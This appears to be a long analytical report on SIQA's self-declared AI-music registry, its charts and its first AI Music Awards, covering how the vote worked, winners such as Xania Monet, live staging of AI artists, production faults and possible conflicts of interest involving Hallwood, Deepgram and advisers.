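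In all three cases, the registry would store the false claim and the app would display it under the name "SIQA Verified", unless SIQA makes checks that it hasn't announced.

Nobody knows how common such lies are. According to an Interspace Music headline, 31% of artists on SubmitHub, a service for pitching songs to playlists and blogs, denied using AI, presumably after its detector had flagged their songs. Some were probably lying, but others may have been wrongly flagged, and we can't tell from the percentage how many were in each group.

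The app could also label a song as AI when the musician has never used AI. If SIQA doesn't check who owns a song, someone could register another musician's recording by mistake or out of spite. SIQA doesn't explain in its announcement how it would prevent this.

### Is "Verified, Not Flagged" a fair slogan?

SIQA uses the phrase "Verified, Not Flagged" to contrast its registry with detectors. It argues that the industry waits until a song is out and then flags, disputes or removes it, which puts the artist under suspicion. Registration lets artists explain their methods first, so that verification becomes "a credential artists carry".

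The argument is strongest for honest artists. Detectors make mistakes, and King (2026), in *Human Enough?*, warns that platforms can harm independent musicians by treating detectors' estimates as verdicts. A registry can also record things that no detector could find in the sound, such as who wrote the lyrics. Venable's *Making AI transparency move through the music value chain* (2026), a law firm article that draws on the music executive Andreea Gleeson, argues that better detection isn't enough and that trust depends on systems that can pass a song's provenance from one company to the next. SIQA's registry could become part of such a system, but the company hasn't named any distributor or streaming service that uses it.

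Most people would take "verified" to mean that someone other than the artist had checked the claim, but SIQA hasn't shown that anyone does. "Declared, Not Flagged" would fit the evidence better. Hypebot's guest article *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) makes a similar complaint about labels for human-made music and proposes independent certification. Ramos's *The Music Verification Stack Is Forming* quotes Oliver Schusser of Apple Music raising the same worry about disclosure rules, asking, "doesn't this just incentivize people to lie?"

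Creators have little reason to hide their use of AI completely, since SIQA's charts and awards are for AI music. But they have a reason to exaggerate their own part in a song, because SIQA publicly celebrates human contribution.

Verifying and flagging mostly deal with different people, although the slogan presents them as alternatives. Registration helps artists who want to be open about using AI, but detectors are needed to find songs by those who don't. The music service Offstep combines the two methods by reserving the right to compare artists' declarations with an automated analysis of the audio. SIQA could do the same without accusing anyone, for example by asking for more evidence when the declaration and the analysis disagree.

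The makers of music generators could provide even better evidence, since they have direct access to the output. The EU's AI Act requires them to mark it in a machine-readable form, and *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to do this for the European Commission. Such a mark could show that Suno produced a recording, but not who wrote the lyrics.

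Until such marks are common, SIQA could check songs by hand. One employee could spend 20 minutes on each song, looking at lyric drafts and the creator's Suno history. This would take about 29 hours a week if registrations arrive at the recent rate of chart submissions, about 87 a week.

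## What were the awards for, and who chose the winners?

The first AI Music Awards had 25 competitive categories, and artists in SIQA's registry chose the winners. They gave four awards to Xania Monet, probably the most famous act in AI music. It is unclear how SIQA picked the nominees, how many artists voted and whether anyone outside the company checked the count.

### What were the categories?

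Reports of the number of awards differ by one. The French dance music station Radio FG, in *IA : les artistes ont désormais leur cérémonie*, reported 25 categories in October, as did the German celebrity news site Viply, in *Erste AI Music Awards in Los Angeles* (2026), on the day of the ceremony. Lawrence counts 26 awards, 20 on stage at Friday's ceremony and six at Thursday's summit. The extra one is almost certainly the SIQA Visionary Award, an honorary prize for will.i.am. SIQA had planned to present it at the ceremony, so the 20 awards there were probably 19 competitive ones and the Visionary Award. But will.i.am recorded the acceptance video at the summit, so Lawrence may have counted the award among the summit's six.

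The main awards are for the song, artist, album and producer of the year, in any genre. At least four genres also had a pair of awards, one for an artist and one for a song. Other awards follow SIQA's classes of AI use, so that songs compete with others made in a similar way. Collaborations and music videos had their own prizes too. These are the winners in 17 of the 25 categories:

| Group | Award | Winner |
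|---|---|---|
| Main | Song of the Year | Xania Monet, "How Was I Supposed To Know?" |
| Main | Artist of the Year | Xania Monet |
| Main | Album of the Year | Xania Monet, *Unfolded* |
| Main | Producer of the Year | DJ Shawn Q |
| Genre | R&B artist | Xania Monet |
| Genre | R&B song | Olivia B. Moore, "Love Notes" |
| Genre | Hip-hop artist and song | Slime Dot, "Big Slime" |
| Genre | Country artist and song | Ava Bently, "Back to Tennessee" |
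| Genre | Gospel artist | Aria Blu |
| Genre | Gospel song | Sheena Taylor, "I Denounce You Satan" |
| Genre | Rock/alternative artist | Rebel Redeemed 316 |
| AI use | AI-Assisted song | The Second Voice, "Let Me Be" |
| AI use | Human + AI Hybrid song | Aries Ivory featuring Eric Bellinger, "Influence" |
| Other | Collaboration | DJ Shawn Q and J. Frequency, "No chains left" |
| Other | Music video | Solomon Ray, "Seated" |

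There was presumably an award for the best Fully AI-Generated song as well, since SIQA has three classes.

Richwine and Ross describe Monet's artist, song and album prizes as the top awards of Friday night, but Lawrence writes that Monet won the album award at the summit on Thursday. Lawrence is probably right, because the Zinstrel article gives the day of each of Monet's four wins and counts the summit awards separately. Richwine and Ross were writing a short news story about Friday's event and may have included the earlier award for simplicity.

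### How did SIQA pick the nominees?

Viply reports that 72 music projects competed. Ava Bently and Slime Dot had six nominations each, though Lawrence calls Bently the most-nominated act without mentioning a tie. Monet had five. If every category had five nominees, there were 125 nominations in total. These three received 17, leaving 108 for the other 69 projects, so SIQA seems to have spread the nominations fairly widely.

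SIQA may have taken the nominees from its charts, asked creators to enter, held a first round of voting or let its staff decide. The method affects what the awards mean, because using the charts would limit voters to songs that were already popular, while staff selection would let the company decide who could win before any artist voted.

Monet's five nominations were all for the main awards or the R&B awards. "How Was I Supposed To Know?", which voters chose as song of the year, was therefore not up for best AI-Assisted song, although it appears to fit that class. A selection based purely on popularity would probably have included it. Perhaps creators had to choose which categories to enter, or SIQA put the song in another class.

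The eligibility period is also unclear. "How Was I Supposed To Know?" was already selling well in September 2025, more than a year before the nominations appeared. SIQA must therefore have either accepted songs more than a year old or based eligibility on when a song was popular rather than when it came out. That seems reasonable for a first ceremony, because those songs had no earlier AI Music Awards to enter. But it gives older songs more time to become famous, and a song from August 2026 had only a few weeks to find listeners before the nominations.

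### How did the vote work?

According to Lawrence, verified artists in the SIQA registry could vote, but not for their own work. SIQA opened the registry on 10 September, nine weeks before the summit, so all the voters had joined within that time. Some may have joined to vote.

SIQA doesn't seem to have published the number of voters. Its charts received songs from 886 artists between April and August, which gives some idea of how many people might have been interested, but not of how many registered or voted. How much a win means depends heavily on turnout. If 40 people voted in a category with five nominees and the most votes won, nine votes could be enough, with the other nominees getting eight, eight, eight and seven. Two friends of a runner-up could then change the result. With 800 voters, the winner would need at least 161 votes, which would be hard to get from friends alone.

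The ban on voting for oneself removes the most obvious form of self-interest, but two nominees in different categories can still agree to vote for each other. If nominees can vote for rivals in their own category, their best tactic is to support someone who has no chance of winning. SIQA may have prevented that tactic by barring nominees from voting in their own categories.

The ban also works only if SIQA knows who created each AI artist. Otherwise, a creator with three invented singers could register all of them, cast three ballots and use one singer's vote to support another. The public doesn't know who created Slime Dot, for example. SIQA may well know, but its announcement of the registry doesn't describe an identity check.

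Artists may have voted in every category or only in those they knew well. R&B made up nearly a third of the songs submitted to SIQA's charts in early 2026. If voters' tastes were similar to that mix and they could vote on everything, an R&B act would have had an advantage in the main categories. That might have helped Monet, but it would have helped any other R&B nominee just as much.

The Grammys are a useful comparison because they are also decided by peer vote. The Recording Academy's *GRAMMY Awards Voting Process*, an undated page whose rules may have changed, limits members to ten categories in up to three genre fields, plus four general awards. It tells them to vote only in their fields of expertise. Committees choose the final nominations in craft categories, and the accounting firm Deloitte counts the ballots. These rules make it harder for the organiser or a group of friends to fix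 a result, though they don't guarantee good taste.

There is no sign that SIQA used an outside firm, which a young company may not want to pay for. There is also no evidence that anyone manipulated the vote. But SIQA could answer many of the questions above at no cost by publishing the number of ballots in each category.

### Who is behind Xania Monet?

Telisha "Nikki" Jones, the poet and designer who created Xania Monet, was 24 when she started writing the poems behind many of Monet's lyrics and 31 when the songs became known. She told Gayle King in a CBS interview that "How Was I Supposed To Know?" came from her father's death when she was eight, according to AfroTech, a news outlet about Black people in technology.

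Jones doesn't sing. Her prompts for Suno include "soulful vocals", "slow tempo", "light guitar" and "heavy drums". When King asked whether this was authentic, Jones said it wasn't a shortcut because "I still put in the work". She described Monet as an extension of herself. Monet's manager, Romel Murphy, says about 90% of the lyrics draw on personal experience, according to The Decoder's *AI artist Xania Monet signs $3 million record deal with Hallwood Media*.

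The first Xania Monet song came out in the summer of 2025, according to CNN's Lisa Respers France in *Xania Monet is the first AI-powered artist to debut*. By September, "Let Go, Let God" had reached number 21 on Billboard's Hot Gospel Songs chart, and "How Was I Supposed To Know?" had topped R&B Digital Song Sales. The sales chart result is less impressive because topping that chart takes so few downloads.

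Radio was a bigger step because station staff had to decide to play the song. Monet became the first known AI act to reach a radio chart, debuting at number 30 on Billboard's Adult R&B Airplay chart dated 1 November 2025, according to The Express Tribune's *AI singer breaks Billboard barrier* (2025). Only 15 reporting stations played the song, though airplay rose 28% in the week to 23 October, according to AllHipHop's *AI Artist Xania Monet Makes Billboard History*. Lawrence reports that Murphy later told the awards audience that iHeartRadio, a large US radio company, had pulled Monet from its stations for being AI, but includes no reply from iHeartRadio.

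In September 2025, before the radio debut, Jones signed a record contract with Hallwood Media, a company led by the former Interscope executive Neil Jacobson. Most reports mention $3 million, but they describe the figure slightly differently. *AI Artists in the Music Industry*, an article in a New York University law journal, calls it a $3 million deal, while AfroTech and Lawrence say that the bidding reached $3 million. The lawyer Abhi Ranade, in *Xania Monet Monet Monet* (2025), describes the deal as worth "up to" that amount. Record contracts often pay part of the money only if the artist delivers more albums or meets sales targets, so Jones may have received much less at the start.

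The songs had earned far less than that. 92Q's *AI Artist Makes Billboard History & Sparks Debate About R&B's Future* gives Billboard's estimate of more than 44 million US streams and about $52,000 in revenue over a few months. If "a few" means four, Monet would need about 19 years at that rate to bring in $3 million. Hallwood was evidently betting on growth, publicity or Jones's future work. The Decoder reports that subsidiaries of the major labels didn't bid while those labels were suing Suno, so Hallwood also faced less competition than usual.

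It's unclear what Hallwood can own. Ranade asks what economic rights could support such a deal when AI generates the melody, harmony and vocals. Jones's lyrics are probably the easiest part to protect, since US copyright covers human writing. Another singer would need permission to record her words, but might not need it to copy only the tune if Suno generated all of it. The contract may therefore depend more on the lyrics, the name Xania Monet and Jones's promise to keep working than on the recordings themselves.

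The deal also drew criticism from R&B singers, including Kehlani. King raised the concern that AI hurts artists who have trained for years, and Jones answered that people work in different ways and that she still listens to Kehlani every day. King also asked about "digital blackface", the use of a Black persona by someone who isn't Black. Jones replied that she is a Black woman and had created Monet herself. This is a good answer to the question of who is behind the character, but it doesn't address the separate complaint that music generators learn from other singers' recordings without their consent.

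### What does the Hybrid award reward?

Eric Bellinger, an R&B singer and songwriter, appears as the guest on "Influence" and is also the person behind its star, Aries Ivory.

"Influence" meets SIQA's definition of a Hybrid if Ivory's voice is a clone of Bellinger's. If Suno or another program created a new voice instead, the song is a duet between a person and a machine and belongs in the AI-Assisted class, where SIQA's first report had put it. Lawrence describes the project but doesn't explain where the voice comes from.

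The voters may have taken "Hybrid" to mean a human and an AI singer sharing a song. The award would then reward people who perform alongside a generated track, rather than voice cloning. Under SIQA's definition, however, a singer in a live duet with an invented voice could not enter.

Bellinger argued against rules in the acceptance speech, saying that music had none before AI and "I don't think the rules should start right now". His view is understandable for a musician, but the category needs a rule about what counts as a Hybrid for the award to mean anything.

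### Slime Dot, Ava Bently and the gospel winners

Slime Dot, a rap and R&B act from Las Vegas, won both hip-hop awards and lost Artist of the Year to Monet. Viply reports that the South African edition of *GQ* wrote about Slime Dot as a real person in May 2026 and later added a note that the artist is a digital avatar with an undisclosed human creator. The songs allude to this, with titles such as "No Soul" and the recurring line "Nothing is real". The avatar accepted the awards by video.

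Ava Bently won both country awards, and the creator's reasons for using AI are unusually strong. She had made music since childhood until an operation in 2017 permanently damaged her vocal cords. She could speak again, but her singing voice didn't return. After a rare heart condition forced her to give up her job, she went back to writing and used AI to sing her lyrics. In one acceptance speech, she said that exactly a year earlier she had been in intensive care after heart surgery. AI replaces an ability she lost, so the usual objection that creators should learn to sing hardly applies to her.

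Gospel acts, which had done well on SIQA's charts, also won outside their own genre. Aria Blu won Best AI Gospel Artist, and Sheena Taylor won Best AI Gospel Song. Aria Blu's "God Don't Play About Me" was also nominated for Song of the Year. Solomon Ray, a Christopher "Topher" Townsend project that had topped Billboard's gospel digital sales chart in 2025, won the video award. Rebel Redeemed 316, the rock winner, spoke of writing songs about addiction, redemption and God, so religious music won more than the gospel categories alone show.

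### What does a peer vote add?

Before the show, Lawrence asked whether artists would vote for the acts that did well on the charts, and afterwards concluded that they had at the top of the ballot. This is true of Billboard's charts, where Monet had made history, but less clear for SIQA's own. Thompsxn Therapy, the gospel act that spent seven weeks at number one in early 2026, won neither gospel award. The act that later spent fourteen weeks at number one had a contract with Warner Music, so it wasn't Monet. The vote seems to have followed fame in the wider music world more closely than SIQA chart position.

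Fame may have helped because the voters had a lot to listen to. Hearing one three-minute song by each of the 72 projects takes more than three and a half hours. Artists who didn't have time probably chose names they knew, and every voter had heard of Monet. In September, on the day it opened the registry to future voters, SIQA had also advertised that the creators behind Monet and Moore would direct performances at the ceremony.

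The R&B song award is the strongest evidence that voters did more than pick the biggest name. They chose Monet as the best R&B artist and gave her Song of the Year, but preferred Moore's "Love Notes" as the best R&B song. This could have happened because "Love Notes" was not up for Song of the Year, or because Monet had a different song in the R&B category. Or R&B fans may have preferred Moore while everyone else voted for the song they had heard of. Vote totals would help to show which explanation is right.

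In principle, fellow creators should also be able to judge skill better than the public. A drummer can hear that a drum part is difficult, which is a large part of the case for letting musicians vote at the Grammys. The argument is weaker for AI music, because other creators can't hear in the finished recording whether a polished song took 300 attempts or three. They may be better at noticing a careless mix or a lyric that ChatGPT probably wrote, but much of the work that Jones and others describe happens before there is anything to listen to. SIQA could make its voters' expertise more useful by showing them how each nominee made the song, with lyric drafts or a few rejected versions.

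Monet already had a record contract and a place in Billboard's history, so the awards mainly added approval from other AI music makers. They probably matter more to winners such as Sheena Taylor and The Second Voice, who had received much less attention. The awards don't show what conventional R&B singers now think of Monet, since critics such as Kehlani presumably had no vote.

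## What happened at the summit and the ceremony?

The SIQA Summit on Thursday, 12 November, was a day of panels for people in the AI music business. The AI Music Awards ceremony on Friday had the usual parts of an awards show, including a red carpet, two hosts, tearful speeches and live acts. Many things went wrong, mostly ordinary production problems. The performances went much better and showed several ways to stage a song with a generated voice.

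### The summit

In its September announcement, SIQA promised panels of "bold, notable industry leaders of AI music" but named only one, Romel Murphy, who manages Monet and runs a company called dai+drm. Scott Stephenson, the chief executive of the sponsor, Deepgram, said in the announcement that his company was backing SIQA to get musicians, engineers and music companies talking about "responsible innovation".

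The summit sounds more like a trade conference than a confrontation with critics. Radio FG told its readers to expect debate as well as prizes, but people who all work in AI music can debate how to label or sell it without asking whether it harms other musicians. SIQA may have invited sceptics too, though it didn't advertise any.

The summit also hosted six of the awards, leaving fewer for Friday's show. One was Album of the Year, a surprising choice for a day of panels because it is among the biggest prizes at most music awards.

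### The ceremony at The Mayan

SIQA held the ceremony at The Mayan, a 1920s theatre in downtown Los Angeles that is now a concert venue and nightclub. The actor, writer and dancer GioVanni Watson hosted it with Lana Hout, who co-hosts the podcast The AI Chicks.

The creators of the AI artists walked the red carpet, which Viply had previewed as one for stars who don't exist. It was held indoors because of rain. Telisha Jones told Richwine and Ross there that AI music is "a new thing that people just have to get used to". Critics could accept her prediction that AI music will last and still dislike the music.

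Watson and Hout opened by comparing AI with the synthesizer, the drum machine and Auto-Tune, the software that corrects a singer's pitch. Each time, they said, "somebody said it wasn't real music". The comparison is a fair warning against dismissing music because its technology is new, but it doesn't show how much credit Suno's users deserve. Someone still has to choose a synthesizer's notes, program a drum machine's beat or sing the vocals that Auto-Tune corrects, while Suno can supply the notes, the beat and the vocals.

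The awards then alternated with performances. Sheena Taylor presented "I Denounce You Satan" before it won the gospel song award, and Eric Bellinger performed "Influence" before it won the Hybrid award. Song of the Year came last.

Many speakers wanted to convince the public that people make this music. While presenting the award for best hip-hop song, the producer Drake Murphy said, "In a world where everybody calls AI fake, the human behind it is real." The award went to Slime Dot, whose creator is anonymous, so the audience could not check this. DJ Shawn Q made the same point in person, describing the winning collaboration with J. Frequency as a chance "to prove to you that we are not robots".

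Speakers also stressed effort, and J. Frequency said that much of what creators do behind the scenes is hard work, "contrary to popular belief". Many nominees told Richwine and Ross that they had stories to tell but lacked some of the skills to set them to music. Both can be true, because someone who can't sing or play may still spend many hours on lyrics and prompts. But the nominees' accounts suggest that AI is replacing musical skills for many of these creators, while the hosts' examples were mostly of tools that musicians added to the skills they had.

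While presenting the country artist award, Romel Murphy complained that iHeartRadio had dropped Monet and accused the company of trying to "gate-keep what fans and what people are listening to". Radio stations always choose what to play, so turning down a song isn't unfair in itself. Murphy would have a better case if iHeartRadio had dropped a song its listeners liked. Monet's airplay was rising in October 2025, but airplay measures what stations decide to broadcast, so it is only indirect evidence of what listeners want.

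Religion came up throughout the evening, including when the hosts were filling gaps in the programme. Aria Blu ended an acceptance speech with a prayer, and DJ Shawn Q gave glory to God. Rebel Redeemed 316, the rock winner, thanked SIQA "for what you're doing to legitimize this space". That legitimacy is probably a large part of what SIQA offers creators who are used to hearing that their music is fake.

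### How do you perform an AI artist live?

At an ordinary concert, the person on stage is usually the one who sang on the record. An AI artist has no body, and the recorded voice may not belong to anyone. The creator therefore has to decide who appears on stage, whether that person sings, and what to do with the generated voice.

SIQA had advertised performances "directed by the creators" behind Monet, Olivia B. Moore, Chaisen Hale and EJ Rogers. The word "directed" left the creators free to have someone else perform. Lawrence describes several solutions, all of which combined live performers with recorded material:

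| Act | Live | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Olivia B. Moore, "Love Notes" | Moore's poem and speech, and a dancer | The song, including its singing |
| Aries Ivory and Eric Bellinger, "Influence" | Bellinger's singing, and a performer playing Ivory | The track, probably including Ivory's voice |
| Chaisen Hale | Singing by John Victor, Hale's "human counterpart" | Hale's video on the screens behind Victor, and probably the backing music |
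| Sheena Taylor, "I Denounce You Satan" | Unclear | Unclear |

**Olivia B. Moore** began with a poem, then spoke over the recording instead of singing or miming, while a dancer acted out the song. The creator then gave handwritten love notes to people in the crowd. Lawrence calls this a model for artists who want to put themselves into the music without "cosplaying" as an AI persona.

It was also probably the most honest of the acts, since nobody pretended to produce the recorded voice. It suits creators who can't sing. Ava Bently, who can speak but no longer sing, could present her country songs the same way. The drawback is that the main musical performance is still a recording, so although the audience gets to know the writer and watch a dancer, it hears the same singing it would at home.

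Eric Bellinger sang live, and Lawrence praised the vocals as "smooth and exceptional". Another person played Aries Ivory. "Influence" is a duet between Bellinger and Ivory, so Bellinger couldn't easily have played both parts. Using a second performer made Ivory look like a separate singer. If Ivory's voice is a clone of Bellinger's, the audience heard Bellinger sing with an imitation of his own voice.

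This approach gives the audience real singing, but it requires a creator who is also a trained vocalist. Most creators who turned to AI because they couldn't sing would have to hire a singer.

John Victor sang while a video of Chaisen Hale played behind him. The cartoon band Gorillaz has long done something similar, with its animated members on screens and human musicians on stage, but Damon Albarn is the main singer on its records and also sings at the concerts. Victor's voice would match Hale's in the same way only if Hale's is a clone of it. Otherwise, the audience heard a human cover of an AI song. That may be a good performance, but listeners could learn little from it about how the recording got its sound.

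These performances gave work to singers and dancers, so they could answer some of the criticism that AI takes work from musicians. Lawrence considered the dancers the high point of the show. One evening can't show whether such work would make up for AI songs not using session singers and producers, especially since creators who only release recordings don't need dancers.

### What went wrong?

Lawrence lists quite a few problems:

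- Videos started without sound.
- Cues came late, leaving silent gaps between parts of the show.
- The hosts announced a presenter called BLASKO who wasn't in the room.
- The show ran long, while people were already queuing outside for The Mayan's weekend nightclub.
- A closing song started during Jones's acceptance speech for Song of the Year. Jones kept talking, but almost nobody could hear her.

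The last of these was the worst because SIQA had organised the evening to celebrate the people behind AI music, but the most successful of them was drowned out while accepting the top song award.

Lawrence attributes the faults to a first-year production rather than to AI, which is almost certainly right. The music generators had finished their work before the show, and a person or an ordinary playback system could have caused any of the faults on the list. The overrun was also predictable. At five minutes each, including the nominees, the walk to the stage and the speech, the 20 awards would take an hour and 40 minutes, not counting performances. A nightclub booking later that night left little room for delays.

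AI acts may still be more vulnerable to such faults than a conventional band. If the sound fails, a singer with a guitar can carry on, but an avatar accepting an award by video can't be heard. Moore could have kept reciting the poem without the track, but the audience would have missed the song. A show with so many recordings needs very reliable playback and more rehearsal, even if no AI is running during the show.

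Richwine and Ross don't mention any technical problems, but this doesn't contradict Lawrence's account, because theirs is a short news story about the winners and the arguments over AI music, with little on the staging. Lawrence's account of the problems is also credible because Zinstrel depends on interest in AI music and had no obvious reason to make the ceremony look bad. That dependence is also a reason to be more cautious about Lawrence's praise for the performances.

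## Why was will.i.am honoured, and how independent is SIQA?

SIQA gave its first Visionary Award, an honorary prize, to will.i.am, the rapper and producer who leads the Black Eyed Peas. The company doesn't seem to have published its reasons or said who made the choice. The lack of explanation matters because will.i.am's management company also signed Xania Monet, the biggest winner of the competitive awards. SIQA has several other ties to people with a stake in its results, but there is no evidence that any of them changed who won.

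SIQA announced the award in September without naming a recipient or explaining what it was for. InternetUA's *У США вперше вручили музичну премію за треки, створені ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters story, reports that musicians who use AI and belong to SIQA chose the winners. That probably applies only to the competitive categories, since honorary awards don't normally have nominees. SIQA's staff, its advisers or a sponsor could have picked will.i.am.

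He accepted in a video recorded at the summit, according to Lawrence. No published account of the show seems to quote the speech. SIQA may well have explained its choice to the audience, but anyone who wasn't there has to guess the reasons from will.i.am's career.

### What has will.i.am done with AI?

Will.i.am has worked on AI as a businessman for several years. He founded and runs FYI.AI, which Adweek describes in a speaker biography as a "Web 3.0 AI messenger". In 2024, the industry conference Canadian Music Week also mentioned the company when it gave him a creators' prize named after the guitarist Nile Rodgers.

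He has also invested in AI music. The generator Udio named him among its backers when it launched in April 2024, but it is unclear whether he still has a stake. Very few of the songs submitted to SIQA's charts come from Udio, so he would have gained little from the rankings.

His work in education is mostly about preparing young people for technology. According to Adweek's biography, he encourages disadvantaged city children to study science, technology, engineering and mathematics so they are ready for a world of AI and robots. In 2022 TIME gave him the first of its TIME100 Impact Awards at a gala in Dubai. He complained there that companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars making cars and machines smarter, while governments don't spend that much making "inner-city kids smarter".

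Will.i.am expects human and AI songs to exist side by side. In *Talking through AI and the future of music with will.i.am*, Albergotti (2024) reports that will.i.am compared music to a grocery store, where human-made songs are the organic section and songs made with technology are the other products. Will.i.am added that "organic doesn't necessarily mean that it's not GMO". US rules bar genetically modified crops from organic food, but he presumably meant that human-made music could still involve some technology.

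By 2026 his predictions had become bolder. At the Grammys that February, two days after SIQA launched its charts, he said it was "probably one of the last years where it's only humans on the red carpet", according to Complex (2026). He compared the change to the arrival of driverless taxis. At the AI Music Awards nine months later, the human creators walked the red carpet.

His views on artists' rights are less clear. Digital Watch's *When Code and Creativity Collide* summarises his discussion with Harvey Mason Jr., the Recording Academy's chief executive, about how AI threatens human creators and what regulation it might need. Both were cautiously optimistic. Mason focused on the industry's current concerns, while will.i.am was more interested in radical possibilities. They also discussed music that AI might create from a person's DNA.

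The grocery comparison suggests that he wants listeners to know what they are getting. SIQA's labels are compatible with that, although they go on AI songs and an organic label would go on human ones. But labelling doesn't settle whether AI companies should pay the musicians whose recordings they train on, which is what many artists are angry about.

This makes will.i.am a plausible choice for a prize called "Visionary". He is famous, he has argued for years that AI will change music, and his presence gave a new ceremony some credibility. SIQA could easily have chosen him for those reasons alone.

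### What does SIQA mean by "independent"?

Wieduwilt reported that SIQA originally claimed to be independent of major labels, streaming services and AI companies. This could refer to ownership. No label or streaming service is known to own any of SIQA, and its only named investor is 1517 Fund. The claim is plausible in that sense, though SIQA hasn't published its shareholder list.

SIQA doesn't meet a stricter standard of independence, which would require it to have nothing to gain from the results or from the success of AI music. Its charts, registry and awards become much more valuable if AI music becomes popular and respectable, so it is promoting the field it measures. Most music awards have a similar interest in their industry, as the Country Music Association does in country music. SIQA's specific ties matter more, because they could in principle lead it to favour one artist over another.

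### Hallwood Media

Hallwood Media has the closest ties to the winners. Taylor (2025), citing Billboard, confirms its contract with Monet. Lawrence pointed out after the show that Hallwood also represents will.i.am. Together, these two clients won five of the 26 awards.

The evidence tying will.i.am to Hallwood is solid but old. Lawrence links to HITS Daily Double's *Neil's Gotta Feeling*, an undated item announcing the management deal. It mentions two recent Latin albums by the Black Eyed Peas, the later of which came out in November 2022, so the item is probably from around 2023. Hallwood may have stopped managing him since then, though Lawrence wrote in the present tense in November 2026.

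The item also shows that Hallwood's head, Neil Jacobson, had worked with will.i.am at the record company Interscope in the 2000s. Their relationship is therefore much older than SIQA or Xania Monet and can be explained without AI music.

Monet's fame is enough to explain four wins in a vote by other artists. Monet also lost the R&B song category to Olivia B. Moore, which would be unexpected if someone had fixed the vote for Hallwood. To change the result, Hallwood would have had to win over many voters or get SIQA to alter the count, and there is no sign that it did either.

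The Visionary Award would have been easier to influence, because a few people could have decided it in private. SIQA was already working with Monet's team on the show, so Hallwood might have suggested will.i.am or arranged the video. This is only a guess, and it would be fairly normal, since organisers of new ceremonies want famous guests and managers seek publicity for their clients. Trading the award for something such as money or Monet's participation would have been improper, but no public evidence suggests that SIQA did so.

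### Romel Murphy and dai+drm

SIQA's announcement listed Monet's manager, Romel Murphy of dai+drm, for the summit, and Lawrence saw him present the award for best country artist.

Murphy couldn't influence the winners by presenting, because voting had already ended. Monet also wasn't nominated for a country award. Murphy did use his time on stage to complain about iHeartRadio's treatment of Monet, which was good publicity for his client.

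The September announcement could have mattered slightly more, because SIQA listed Monet first among the acts and promoted Monet's manager as an industry leader. Future voters might have taken this as a hint about whom SIQA considered important, though most probably knew of Monet already. There is no evidence that Murphy helped choose the nominees or had access to the votes.

### Deepgram and the unnamed sponsors

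The tie to Deepgram is certain, because SIQA itself names the company as a sponsor of the awards. Deepgram has more than 1,300 business customers, including the communications company Twilio, and it has no obvious stake in whether Xania Monet or Ava Bently wins a prize.

Deepgram is, however, an AI company, and SIQA can hardly claim to be fully independent of AI companies while one helps pay for its awards. Deepgram benefits if people become more comfortable with artificial voices, so its money could make SIQA less willing to criticise such voices. This would affect what SIQA says about AI in general more than who wins its awards, and there is no evidence that Deepgram has influenced either.

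SIQA describes its sponsors as "a collective of music and tech companies", and the others could be more of a problem. There is no evidence that Suno or Hallwood is a sponsor. If Suno were, SIQA would be taking money from the company whose program most of its creators use. If Hallwood were, a record company would be helping to pay for a show at which its own artist won the main awards. SIQA could settle the question by publishing a full list of sponsors and the amounts they paid.

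### Voters whom SIQA registers and ranks

The artists who vote in the awards are also SIQA's users. The company verifies them, assigns or records the class of their songs, and ranks those songs on its charts. It also seems to run the vote.

This gives SIQA a lot of control over who can take part. If it had rejected 50 hip-hop artists' registrations as incomplete in the week before the vote, even for a good reason, that might have changed who won the hip-hop awards, and outsiders would never have known. SIQA's decisions about classes can also determine which prize a song competes for. There is no evidence that it used either power to help a particular artist.

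Chart success may have made some artists better known to voters, though it didn't win Thompsxn Therapy a gospel award. It is less likely that artists voted to please SIQA in the hope of better treatment on its charts, because they would have needed to know whom the company wanted to win and believe that it could see their ballots.

Like SIQA, Billboard runs both charts and awards, and the Billboard Music Awards are largely based on its chart data. SIQA's arrangement is harder to check because it hasn't published its chart weights or the number of votes.

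### Is Zinstrel's editor a SIQA adviser?

Marcus Lawrence, the editor of Zinstrel, has supplied much of what is publicly known about the awards, including the voting rule and the connection between Hallwood's two clients. He also serves on SIQA's Creative Advisory Council, according to The AI Musicpreneur's comparison of AI music news sites.

Lawrence's council seat is the least certain of the ties. Neither SIQA nor Zinstrel seems to have confirmed it publicly, and The AI Musicpreneur, which reported it, is a competitor. Its owner, Wieduwilt, rates his own site "best overall for working pros" in the same comparison. But he mentions the seat in passing while praising Zinstrel, so he probably didn't mean it as an attack. He is probably right, although Lawrence may have joined or left the council at any time.

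It is also unclear what the council does, whether SIQA pays its members, and whether they have any say in the awards. Nothing shows that the council advised on the honorary prize, though that would be a natural job for such a group.

The more immediate concern is that, if Lawrence advises SIQA, the most detailed account of its ceremony comes from someone with a reason to want the company to succeed. That should make readers more cautious about the praise for the performances and the conclusion that the vote matched the charts. It is less of a reason to doubt Lawrence's account of the technical problems and the Hallwood connection, which an adviser trying to protect SIQA could have left out.

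Richwine and Ross, who write from outside the AI music business, agree with Lawrence on Monet's main wins. They can't confirm everything, but their agreement makes it very unlikely that Lawrence got the most important results wrong.

### What safeguards does SIQA have?

SIQA's main safeguards for the awards are that artists can't vote for their own work and that only verified artists can vote, which should keep out fans and people with no connection to AI music. For the charts, The AI Musicpreneur reports that artists classify their own songs and a person then reviews them. That review may catch some wrong labels, but it doesn't address conflicts of interest.

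SIQA doesn't seem to have publicly answered questions about Hallwood, its sponsors or its advisers. It isn't necessarily being evasive, because hardly anyone seems to have asked. It may also have a conflict-of-interest policy that it hasn't announced.

The Grammys have more detailed rules for voters. The Recording Academy's *Voting and Solicitation Guidelines* include a code of conduct that bars voters from letting others suggest, direct or influence their choices, though the wording may have changed since. The Recording Academy can disqualify entries if someone breaks the guidelines, and can suspend or expel members who take part in improper campaigning for votes.

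Nominees who agreed to vote for each other would break the Academy's code and could lose their nominations, but SIQA hasn't announced a rule against vote trading. A written ban with a penalty would be easy to introduce, although private deals would still be hard to detect.

The Recording Academy's experience also shows that rules for voters aren't enough. In January 2020 its ousted chief executive, Deborah Dugan, alleged in a legal complaint that people with conflicts of interest sat on the committees that chose Grammy nominees. The Academy disputed her account, but it abolished most of those committees the following year. SIQA, too, is most exposed to conflicts of interest in decisions that a few people make before or outside the vote. It could deal with much of the problem by naming the people who choose its nominees and honorary winners, and having them step aside when they have business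 with a candidate.

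## Should AI music have its own charts and awards?

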